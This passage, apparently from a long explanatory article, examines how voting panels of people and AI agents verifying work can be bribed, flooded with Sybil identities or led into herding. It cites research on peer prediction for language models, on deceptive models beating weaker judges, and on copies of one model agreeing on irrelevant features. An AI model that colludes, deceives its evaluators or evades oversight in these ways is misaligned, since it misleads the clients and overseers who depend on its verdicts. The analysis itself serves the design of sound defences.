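If c is $5 and L is $20, copying still pays when the scores change in fewer than a quarter of rounds. Bittensor acknowledges this limit and advises the owners of its marketplaces to design tasks on which miners must keep improving.

A copier who earns slightly less than honest validators may also keep copying, because the alternative is handing the tokens to another validator, who by default keeps 18% of the income. According to *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, copying can remain worthwhile until its income per token falls below 82% of the median. The proof covers single rounds, and the paper leaves longer horizons as an open problem.

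A panel that judges one program once has no earlier votes to copy, and sealed voting hides the current ones. But all five reviewers know that most programs pass, so they can easily agree on "correct" without examining the program.

### The P plus epsilon bribe

In 2014 Buterin considered an attacker with 1% of the votes who announces a false answer and offers a tiny payment to anyone who votes for it. In theory, the payment makes the false answer more attractive to agree on. He dismissed this as absurd in practice, because voters would all have to abandon an established answer at once. Anyone who took the payment while the others stayed with the truth would lose the much larger reward for voting with the majority.

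A year later he described a bribe, conceived by Andrew Miller, that removes this risk. The briber promises P + ε to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. Here ε (epsilon) is a small extra amount, such as one cent. A smart contract can make the promise binding. The payments become:

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | P | P + ε |
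| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

Voting for the false answer now pays more whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. If all voters choose it, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Buterin stresses that the bribe works even on voters who are certain the false answer will lose, because they expect to collect the bribe.

Suppose the shipping program is faulty and the reward for each of its five reviewers is $10. The programmer promises $10.01 to anyone who votes "correct" and loses. At most two reviewers can be on the losing side, so the programmer needs to set aside only $20.02 to win the $1,000 in escrow. (In so small a panel, a reviewer may find the other four tied. Either vote then wins and pays $10, so taking the bribe is never worse than refusing it, but it isn't always better.)

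Commit-reveal doesn't prevent this, because the contract can pay the bribe after the votes are revealed. By the earlier formula for coordinated blocs, only 38% of a large panel has to take the bribe for it to work if the other voters are right 80% of the time.

The attack is free only when it succeeds. If three of the five reviewers ignore the offer and report the fault, the programmer pays the other two and loses the escrow. Buterin points out that the same bribe should work against Bitcoin, where miners earn their reward only if the version of the ledger they extend becomes the accepted one. A briber could promise 25.01 bitcoins to miners who would otherwise lose a reward of 25. He suggests that Bitcoin may have survived because attackers can't be sure that enough miners would take the bribe, and thinks that Schelling games may work in practice for the same reason. This hope is reasonable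 for a panel of people who care about the verdict, but less convincing for software that its owners have configured to maximise income.

### Ways to resist the bribe

The simplest defence is to make voters in the minority lose a deposit D, so the bribe has to exceed P + D. With a penalty of $100, the programmer must promise $110.01 and set aside $220.02. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc, who designed the prediction market Truthcoin, with a version in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, until a minority of just under half loses its whole deposit. A successful bribe still costs nothing, but fewer attackers can afford to promise it. However, once voters expect the bribe to work, anyone who votes truthfully risks losing $100 as well as the reward.

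Appeals let a later vote decide who was right in an earlier one. In Kleros, each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. Jurors' rewards depend on the final ruling, so an attacker has to win the last round without knowing which round that will be. Rahman and colleagues favour larger panels and higher fees on appeal because these measures raise the cost of capturing the vote only when a dispute persists.

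Buterin sees two weaknesses in a system where every round judges the one before. First, an attacker could make the verdict of one distant round predictable by paying everyone in it, whoever wins. Voters in the round before would then follow that verdict, as would voters in every earlier round, so corrupting thousands of rounds would cost little more than corrupting one. Second, even an endless series of rounds offers limited protection, because voters care less about distant rewards. If each round pays $10 and voters value each round 1% less than the one before, all the rewards together are worth about $1,000 to them. A $1,000 deposit would give similar protection more simply.

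Voters might also try to take the briber's money and still report the truth. Suppose the winners among 100 voters split a fixed pot of $1,000. If the voters arrange for 51 to vote for the truth and 49 for the false answer, the truth wins, the 51 share the pot and the 49 collect the bribe. But the winners get at most about $20 each, so a bribe of $21 gives all of them a reason to switch, and if they do, the false answer wins. Voting at random, say for the truth 60% of the time, fails for the same reason. Buterin observes that if the false vote pays more, a voter earns the most by casting it every time.

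The most drastic defence is to split the system, which Augur, an early prediction market, used as its last resort. In a serious dispute, its token divides into versions, one for each answer, and holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. Traders have little reason to use a market that settles on falsehoods, so tokens in the false version should lose most of their value. A briber would have to compensate voters for their entire holdings. But the system can duplicate only what it issues. The client's $1,000 exists once, so somebody must still decide which version controls it. Splitting is also too disruptive for everyday disputes, such as whether one shipping program works.

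### Paying for information instead of agreement

Economists have looked for payments that make an honest report worthwhile even when the voter expects to be in the minority. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one, which they called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It uses each voter's report to predict what another voter, the peer, will report, and pays the first voter according to how accurate the prediction is.

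Take the earlier reviewers, who are right 80% of the time when 5% of programs are faulty. If one of them finds a fault, the probability that a peer will report a fault is 30%. If she finds none, the probability is 21%. The designer works out both numbers in advance, and the mechanism converts her report into the matching forecast. It then pays her

1 − (forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the peer reports a fault and 0 if not. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that her expected payment is highest when the forecast matches what she believes. After finding a fault she believes 30%, so she should report it, even though the peer will probably disagree.

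The incentive is weak, however. Reporting the fault earns her only about 0.009 more than hiding it, or 93 cents if the full payment is $100. The designer also has to know how common faults are and how accurate the reviewers are. Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria. If all reviewers call every program "correct" without looking, each earns 0.96, compared with 0.82 for honest reviewers, and nobody gains by deviating.

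In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had participants play a peer-prediction game repeatedly online. The players learned to coordinate on equilibria in which their answers carried no information, whereas most players were truthful when their pay didn't depend on other players' reports. The peer-prediction payment thus made reports worse in a setting where honesty took no extra effort.

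Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for the designer to know the probabilities. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how many voters will give each answer. An answer then scores

log(actual share/predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions. If voters predict that 20% will report a fault and 30% do, reporting a fault scores log 1.5, or 0.41, although it is the minority answer. "Correct" scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Voters earn a second score for accurate predictions. The method relies on the fact that a voter who found a fault has reason to expect more such reports than other voters do, so she should expect her own answer to be more common than predicted. Prelec's proof assumes a large number of voters who start with the same beliefs.

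A coordinated bloc can raise its members' scores by making false predictions. Suppose votes split evenly and honest voters predict this. One voter in five belongs to a bloc whose members all answer "correct" and predict that only 40% of voters will do so. This lowers the predicted share from 50% to 48%, and "correct" earns a score of 0.045. If the answer and prediction scores count equally, the false prediction lowers each member's total by 0.020, so each member still gains.

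### Many questions and one irrelevant feature

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to make blind agreement worthless in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Shnayder and colleagues extended it beyond yes-or-no questions in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Voters answer several similar questions. The rule pays 1 when two voters agree on the same question and deducts 1 when one voter's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. The expected payment is

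P(agree on the same question) − P(agree across different questions).

The second term measures how often the two would agree without looking at the question. If "yes" and "no" are equally often correct, and both voters use the same strategy, the payments are:

| Strategy of both voters | Agree on the same question | Agree across questions | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
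| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Check, and be right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Check, and always be right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Say "yes" if the question has an even number of words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two voters who are each right 80% of the time agree with probability 0.68, because both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Approving everything, which paid best under the earlier rule, now earns nothing.

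But voters can collude by basing their votes on whether a question has an even number of words. If half the questions do, the colluders earn as much as voters who never err. If the feature they use occurs in a fraction f of the questions, they earn 2f(1 − f), which is more than the honest voters' 0.18 for any f between 10% and 90%.

Colluders don't need a majority either. When a word counter is paired with an honest voter, their answers are unrelated and both earn 0. If the rule picks peers at random and a share g of them count words, a voter who counts words earns 0.5g on average and an honest voter earns 0.18(1 − g). Counting words pays better once g exceeds 26%, or at a lower share if checking costs anything.

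Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that the quality of a piece of work often takes a lot of effort to judge, but the work usually has some feature that everybody can agree on with less effort, such as the length of an essay. If payment depends only on the evaluators' reports, there is no way to tell whether they agreed about quality or about length.

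Copies of one AI model may not need to agree on a feature beforehand, as human colluders do. They process the same text in the same way, so a confident tone or a familiar phrase can push them all towards the same answer without communication or intent to cheat. Li and Hai's repeated samples from one model had almost perfectly correlated errors, which suggests how strong this effect can be. Two copies that always agree and are right 80% of the time earn 0.5, the same as two voters who are always right.

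The rule can therefore reward voters for running the most popular model instead of the best one. Suppose a new model is right 95% of the time, its peers are right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. The new model earns 0.27. A copy of the most popular model, which is also right only 80% of the time, earns 0.5 when paired with another copy and 0.18 when paired with an independent voter. It outearns the better model once more than 28% of its peers are copies. If voters switch to the popular model as a result, the panel's errors become more correlated over time.

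### Peer prediction for verifiers and language models

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted errors to address the verifier's dilemma. Each verifier reports that a piece of work is honest, is dishonest, or contains a particular flag. A table sets the score for every pair of reports, and each verifier receives the average of their scores against all the others. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a table that keeps the largest score as small as possible. Under this table, a verifier who checks and reports truthfully must expect to gain at least δ (delta) after costs, and one who lies or doesn't check must expect to lose at least δ.

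In the worked example, half of the stages of a computation carry a flag. The unit of payment is the cost of computing one stage, δ is 0.2, and the largest score is 7.4. A verifier who finds nothing and says so gains 0.22 on average, while one who reports "honest" without checking loses 0.22. Because of the planted errors, these incentives hold even when nobody cheats, and they remain as long as less than 4.5% of the work is dishonest.

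The guarantee against collusion is much narrower. With n verifiers and a largest score of N, Zhao and colleagues prove that honesty remains the best policy if the number of malicious and colluding verifiers is at most

δ/(2N) × (n − 1).

In the example, this is about 1.4% of the other verifiers, so the guarantee covers even one rogue verifier only if the panel has at least 75 members. The scheme may withstand more than its designers can prove, but it isn't safe to assume that it protects a small panel.

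The proof also assumes that colluders pool their money but not their observations. If they share observations, one can check the work and the others can copy the result. Zhao and colleagues show that whenever a table of this kind rewards agreement, colluders who have seen different things can earn more by all reporting the same thing. They consider this fairly harmless because at least one colluder has checked the work. Their reasoning holds for lazy colluders when checks are accurate, although the panel then counts one observation several times. It doesn't hold for a bloc that somebody has paid to approve a faulty program. They also don't consider fake identities, and they leave the rule for turning reports into a verdict to future work.

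Rahman and colleagues find no practical use of such truth-elicitation schemes in decentralised prediction markets, despite the schemes' formal guarantees. They blame this partly on the schemes' complexity and sensitivity to Sybil attacks. The schemes can also fail when voters rely on the same source of information, for example when AI reviewers all read the same test report.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. It has several different models judge another model's answers and rewards the judges with a score, devised by Yuqing Kong, that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues object to using this score for verification because it gives full marks to a verifier who reverses every report, calling honest work dishonest and vice versa. Distinguishing reversed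 reports from honest ones therefore requires information from outside the score.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen use a form of peer prediction that rewards a model's answer for helping a separate model predict what others will answer. The separate model can be much weaker than the ones it evaluates. Models used as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for supervising models stronger than the available judges. But answers that follow a shared irrelevant feature also help predict one another, so the result doesn't remove the problem of the word counters.

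## Sybil attacks: one party with many identities

The payment rules in the previous section treat each account as a separate voter. A party who owns many accounts can make them all agree without having to find, pay or trust accomplices. By the earlier formula for coordinated blocs, an attacker needs 41 identities to outvote, on average, 100 honest voters who are each right with probability 0.7. The number of correct honest votes varies, so 41 identities win 54% of the time and 55 win 95% of the time. If accounts are nearly free, the attacker can keep adding them to improve the odds.

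### Why open networks can't count their members

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that there is no reliable way to tell how many parties control the accounts on a large open network. A computer's only evidence about an unfamiliar computer is the messages that computer sends. Without a trusted authority to certify identities, the only way to tell two of them apart is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone.

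Douceur considers three such tasks: replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data, and solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. In the puzzle, the challenger sends a random number, and the identity must find other numbers to put around it so that the hash of the whole string ends in a required number of zeros. Finding those numbers takes repeated guessing, but the challenger can check a solution at once.

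Any such test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass. If that member has a laptop and an attacker has a thousand times as much computing power, the attacker can pass under a thousand identities. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because if members join one by one, an attacker can reuse the same machine to pass as one identity after another, without limit. Tests of storage are a partial exception, because the challenger can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but honest members then have to devote most of their storage to the test.

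Letting members vouch for newcomers gives attackers more ways to add false identities. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker with five accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can present a different identity to each group of five. Among 100 honest members, that gives the attacker 20 accepted identities. At 20 identities per attacker, a system that can survive 30% false identities would survive only 1.5% dishonest parties.

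Douceur concludes that preventing the attack without an authority requires that members have nearly equal resources, that everyone tests all identities at the same time, and that more members vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate the addresses. A client who personally knows five reviewers doesn't have this problem, because the client is then the authority.

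### Which rules reward splitting

The value of extra identities depends on how the mechanism weights votes. Suppose a wallet with t tokens gets weight f(t). Someone who spreads T tokens equally over k wallets gets a total weight of

k × f(T/k).

| Weight of a wallet | 100 tokens in one wallet | 100 tokens in 100 wallets |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per wallet | 1 | 100 |
| Square root of its tokens | 10 | 100 |
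| Number of its tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Square of its tokens | 10,000 | 100 |

Only weights proportional to tokens give holders no reason to split or merge their wallets. Squared weights give more voting power to holders who merge their wallets, and the first two rules give more to those who split them.

A designer might weight each wallet's vote by the square root of its tokens to limit the influence of large holders. In the earlier panel, one wallet holds 25% of the tokens and 75 others hold 1% each. Square-root weights cut the large holder's share of the vote from 25% to about 6% if the tokens stay in one wallet. If the holder splits them evenly over 25 wallets, the share returns to 25%, and with 226 wallets the holder has a majority. A minimum holding of 1% per wallet would limit the holder to 25 wallets, but it would also exclude anyone with less than 1%.

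Accuracy weights have the same weakness. Under the log-odds rule, a voter who is right 60% of the time and submits the same answers from six accounts outweighs a voter with one account who is right 90% of the time. Each of the six accounts has a genuine track record. A voter with a bad record can also escape it by opening a new account.

### Voting rules that withstand false names

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting extra votes under other names. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules have this property, treat all options alike and never reward a voter for abstaining. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks the option every voter prefers, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin. With more options, it draws two at random and chooses between them in the same way.

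To see why, suppose each of two options has one vote. The rule treats them alike, so each must have an even chance of winning. A second vote for the first option can't lower its chance, because otherwise that voter would do better to abstain. It can't raise the chance either, because then the first supporter could gain by casting a second vote under another name. The chance must therefore stay even at two votes to one. The same argument applies to each further vote, so the chance is still even at 100 to one.

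Under this false-name-proof rule, five honest reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would reach the correct verdict only 66% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer would do alone. A majority vote of the same five would be right 94% of the time. With a large panel, a coin toss would almost always decide the verdict.

The client can make the rule harder to manipulate by treating the two answers differently, for example by rejecting the program unless everyone approves it. Extra approvals then gain the programmer nothing, but any single account can block the payment. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that this kind of sacrifice is generally unavoidable for rules that don't use chance. They find an exception when voters choose a set of items and a voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others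 win.

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each extra vote cost c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If option A gets a votes and option B gets b, with a ≥ b and at least one vote for each, their best rule picks A with probability

min(1, ½ + c(a − b)).

Each extra vote costs c and raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. A lead of 1/(2c) votes makes the result certain. As the number of voters grows, smaller leads become rare, so the rule almost always agrees with an honest majority. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs of extra identities.

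But the required lead can be very large. If a false verdict is worth $1,000 to the programmer and another account costs $10, c is 0.01 and certainty requires a lead of 50 votes. If another account costs five cents, the required lead is 10,000 votes.

Supporters of the same option can also share the cost. Suppose c is 0.15 and the honest vote is tied at two each. If both supporters of A cast one extra vote, each pays 0.15, and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.30 to each of them. The best rule that withstands such groups picks A with probability

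min(1, ½ + c × (1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1))).

With many voters, the sum in brackets is close to log(a/b), so when c is 0.1, a two-to-one majority wins only about 57% of the time, however many people vote.

The theorems require that an extra vote never benefit the voter who casts it, whatever the other voters do. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* instead analyzes how likely the correct outcome is when a designer can make false names rarer but can't prevent them. It models each voter as drawing a number of identities at random. Cheating that is unrelated to which answer a voter supports mostly adds noise. If ten of 100 voters have ten accounts each and the rest have one, the formula for unequal weights gives about 33 effective votes, still enough for a reliable majority if voters are right 70% of the time. If the 90 extra accounts all belonged to one attacker,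 the false answer would almost always win.

### Drawing the panel at random

A lottery prevents an attacker from choosing which accounts will judge a particular program. An attacker who owns 30% of a large pool has a 16% chance of getting at least three seats out of five, and about a 3% chance of getting at least 11 out of 21.

But the attacker can win without a majority of the seats, because honest members also make mistakes. If they err 20% of the time, each seat produces a wrong vote with probability

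0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44,

and the majority of a 21-seat panel is wrong 28.8% of the time.

| Seats | Attacker has a majority of seats | Verdict is wrong | Verdict is wrong without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 39% | 6% |
| 11 | 8% | 34% | 1% |
| 21 | 3% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 11% | under 0.01% |

If an attacker owns 30% of the pool, the error rate of a 21-seat panel is roughly ten times the attacker's chance of holding a majority of the seats. Larger panels reduce the error rate in this case because 30% is below 37.5%, the share at which a bloc can expect to outvote voters who are right 80% of the time. If the attacker owns 40%, larger panels increase the error rate, from 54% with five seats to 57% with 21.

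An attacker who can resubmit rejected work also gets a newly drawn panel each time. An attacker with 30% of the pool has an 83% chance of holding a majority on a five-seat panel at least once in ten attempts. The client can limit this by charging for each submission or sending resubmitted work to the same panel.

The lottery doesn't limit the attacker's share of the pool. If the pool has 100 honest accounts, 43 false ones make up 30% of it and 900 make up 90%. The attacker also must not be able to predict the draw when opening accounts, or they can keep opening more until enough of them are due to win. Random selection therefore needs a separate defence that makes identities scarce, and Kleros uses stake for this.

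### Charging for each identity

A panel that gives each account an equal vote could charge a fee to open an account. At $25 each, 41 accounts would cost $1,025, slightly more than the escrow for the shipping program. But the attacker can reuse the accounts on the next program, and honest reviewers also have to earn back the fee.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for both honest reviewers and the attacker. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,000 for a week costs about 96 cents. Forty-one such deposits would cost the attacker about $39, although the attacker would first need $41,000. Slashing usually adds nothing to that cost if the attacker wins the vote. Weighting votes by stake avoids having to count parties but favours richer voters.

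Fortytwo is a network in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. It requires new participants, called nodes, to do computing work, which Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) call "compute stake" in *Fortytwo*. Each new node chooses its fields, such as mathematics or programming, and must solve enough test questions in them. The network varies the questions at random so that operators can't memorise the answers. Nodes then build up a reputation, which gives weight to their rankings. If a node's reputation falls too low, the network resets it to zero and the node must retake the tests. An operator with k identities must complete k sets of tests and run a model k times in every round.

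Fortytwo also looks for nodes that favour one another by recording how often one node ranks another in the top half. With 35 nodes, random rankings would put a given node there about 51% of the time. If the rate exceeds 1.2 times this, or about 62%, the network cuts the weight exponentially. With the weakest penalty that Larin and colleagues call typical, two nodes that always favour each other keep about 2% of their weight, while two that do so 60% of the time keep all of it. The formula ignores quality, so honest nodes that repeatedly rank an excellent node in the top half would trigger the same penalty.

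In the developers' own simulations, running more than one identity isn't worthwhile if the penalty is strong enough and the entry tests require much more resources than later participation. They list proofs of robustness against specific attacks as an open question. Demanding tests also deter honest newcomers. Douceur's point about simultaneous testing still applies, because an attacker with one good model can take the tests a hundred times in succession. Each additional identity requires more resources, but nobody can tell from a passed test who controls the identity.

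A pass shows only that the account has access to a competent model. In the main experiment, the developers themselves ran 35 nodes on three models: GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B. The group scored 85.9% on 198 graduate-level science questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. This suggests that ranking answers can work better than counting them, but it isn't evidence that the system resists Sybil attacks. The developers' more relevant finding is that accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 30% of nodes giving random or adversarial rankings, although random rankings are much easier to outvote than a coordinated bloc.

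### Proving that a person exists

Proof of personhood ties an account to one human, for example through a biometric scan or other people who vouch for them. A personhood credential lets someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing their name. To prevent double voting, the credential can produce the same code each time its holder votes on a question, so the mechanism can reject the second vote. It uses a different code for each question so that no one can track the holder across questions.

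Somebody has to issue the credentials, so the system again depends on a trusted authority. People can also rent their credentials out. If 41 people each rent out theirs for $20, the programmer pays $820 for a chance at the $1,000 escrow, and every identity check succeeds.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither biometrics nor social ties can establish that an AI agent is unique, because it has no body and its operator can copy it at almost no cost. A credential can show that a real person runs an agent without limiting how many agents that person runs. If a panel checks credentials when accounts open but gives each account a vote, one verified person can fill every seat. To prevent this, the panel has to count votes per person.

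The same paper suggests defining a unique agent by a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator or a deposit, and notes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. A model fingerprint wouldn't identify the owner, since two strangers may run the same model and one person may run several different ones. It could help with the separate problem of detecting copies that add no evidence.

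*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a person or company that has passed an identity check, and uses a cryptographic proof to keep their details private. This makes somebody accountable for the agent and lets the panel count by owner. The panel still needs a limit per owner, because one owner could register many agents. Even with a limit, one person could set up several companies.

### What a registry of agents can show

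ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, gives each agent a permanent public identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and batch transactions created 48% of the agents, up to 182 at a time. This pattern resembles a Sybil attack but could have an innocent explanation. For example, Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Evenly spread ownership, in turn, could hide a Sybil attack. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% of wallets owned only 12.1% of the agents, but 85.2% of the agents with usable descriptions used one of two template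 texts. Those agents could belong to thousands of customers of the same services or to a few operators with thousands of wallets, and the registry doesn't record which.

ERC-8004 also has a feedback registry, which doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another wallet. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. If a vote on the shipping program cost 5.5 cents, 41 votes would cost $2.26.

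The paper flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils. These flags are inferences from behaviour and don't prove common ownership. If the flags are correct, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base have no valid feedback.

An attacker might need only one identity, because the registry's average includes scores of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Restricting scores to a fixed range would prevent this, but someone could still submit thousands of ordinary-looking scores.

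The ERC-8004 standard warns about Sybil attacks and requires anyone who requests an average to specify which reviewers to include, so the user has to work out which reviewers are separate and honest. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but the paper found no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks.

*AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agents in blockchain markets by October 2026. It proposes limiting losses without counting parties, by capping payments to an attacker's accounts according to the capacity of their links to the rest of the market. Opening more accounts on the attacker's side doesn't raise the cap. This suits a market with many small payments better than a panel that can release the whole escrow with one wrong verdict.

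### Mass accounts of AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, shows how easily one owner can acquire many accounts. In early 2026 the security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. That is more than twice the 41 identities needed to outvote the 100 honest voters. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

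*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the accounts, roughly 12%, posted or commented, or 11 per owner. The number of owners may also be too high. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Of these, 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people may have created them just for Moltbook, and 6.7% had handles in a pattern typical of automatic registration.

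Estimates of how many agents shared an operator depend on the method. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups with matching names, the largest with 167 members. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for duplicate posts, matching activity times, numbered names and agents that replied to themselves. It found at least one of these signs in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. One message, a command to create a crypto token, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. An agent's reply to its own post is weak evidence that its owner has other accounts, so 13.7% may be too high. But both methods would miss an operator who gave each account an unrelated name and its own schedule and style.

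Language models make that disguise easy. Keeping up dozens of convincing accounts once took a lot of human work, which is one reason operators reused names and text. A model can now give each account its own history and a different report on the shipping program. The main remaining cost is running the model, and an operator who doesn't care about the truth can skip testing the program.

None of these Moltbook studies shows that anyone used the accounts to change a verdict on a question of fact. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that false identities can distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal, including a majority vote. It adds that an attacker can also take over other people's agents. Those agents would pass even a perfect identity check, because they have separate owners.

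## Agents that talk to each other before they vote

Even if every account belongs to a different party, voters can influence one another before they vote. Many systems encourage this by having AI agents exchange answers and reasons over several rounds before the count. Discussion can improve the verdict, because a reviewer who has tested a cross-border order can tell the other four about the fault. But it can also spread mistakes, and a dishonest agent can use it to mislead the others.

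### Copying the first voters

Suppose reviewers who are each right 70% of the time vote on the shipping program one after another, and each sees all the earlier votes. Good and faulty programs are equally common. The first reviewer votes according to her finding. So does the second, because if his finding contradicts her vote, the evidence is balanced and he may as well trust his own. If both approve, the odds that the program is good are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1. If a third reviewer then finds a fault, the odds fall only to 2.3 to 1, so she should still approve. Since she would have approved whatever she found, the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her vote. He and everyone after him face the same odds as she did.

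Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

In this example, a cascade starts as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. With q = 1 − p, it settles on the wrong answer with probability

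q²/(p² + q²),

which is 0.155 for p = 0.7. Eleven reviewers who vote in turn therefore reach the right verdict about 84% of the time, and so do a thousand. With sealed votes, eleven would be right 92% of the time and 101 almost always. Yet nobody in the cascade is being lazy or irrational. A reviewer who copies is right more often than one who relies on her own tests, but her vote adds nothing to the panel's knowledge. On average, only the first three or four votes carry any information.

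The final tally doesn't show whether reviewers voted independently. If eleven independent reviewers all approve in a sealed vote, the odds that the program is good are over 11,000 to 1. If they vote in turn and can see the earlier votes, the odds after the same result are only 5.4 to 1, because nine of them would have approved regardless of their own judgment.

Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. If a later reviewer is known to be right 90% of the time and finds a fault, the 9 to 1 odds in favor of her finding outweigh the 5.4 to 1 odds against it, and her dissent gives the next reviewer a reason to use his own finding again. But voting in turn also makes manipulation easier. A programmer who secretly controls the first two votes can decide the verdict of a panel of any size, whereas in a sealed vote he would need about 41 votes to outweigh 100 honest reviewers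 who are each right 70% of the time. Rewards for matching the majority make the problem worse, because they encourage a reviewer to copy the others even when she is sure they are wrong.

### Herding among language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested whether language models follow early choices in this way. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some saw how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents saw no counts, while 16 populations of 720 agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In half of those 16 populations, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

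When the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. This was true of all 13 models, and of 12 when counts were shown but the order was random. Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far the recommendations moved from those of agents who saw no counts. When only counts were visible, the models moved on average about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab. When the order also reflected popularity, they moved four times as far as people had.

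People also corrected themselves better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, later choices were closer than earlier ones to what people chose without seeing counts. Among the models, later choices were sometimes closer and sometimes further away, and the change averaged near zero when the list was in order of popularity.

More capable models herded less. With the ordered list, GPT-5 moved about as far as people did, and Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. Newer models may therefore do better, although less herding didn't guarantee that a population would recover from a bad start. The comparison with people is rough because people heard the music and could choose how many songs to try. Recommending songs is also a matter of taste, so the agents had no correct answer to find. The experiment shows how strongly models respond to a running tally,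 but not how often this would produce a false verdict.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises earlier herding experiments in which a single agent reads made-up counts of how many peers chose each answer. Advanced models recognise the classic experiment and may respond as the experimenter expects. When agents had to infer their peers' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding shrank considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues used real choices by earlier agents, which answers part of the objection, but their agents still saw explicit counts. Together, the two results suggest that a designer who wants discussion should at least hide the running tally.

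### When to stop a discussion

If agents revise their answers as they talk, the verdict depends on when the system stops them. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* gives an example with three agents and a mathematics problem whose answer is 13. In the first round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, one agent finds its mistake and the majority shifts to 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

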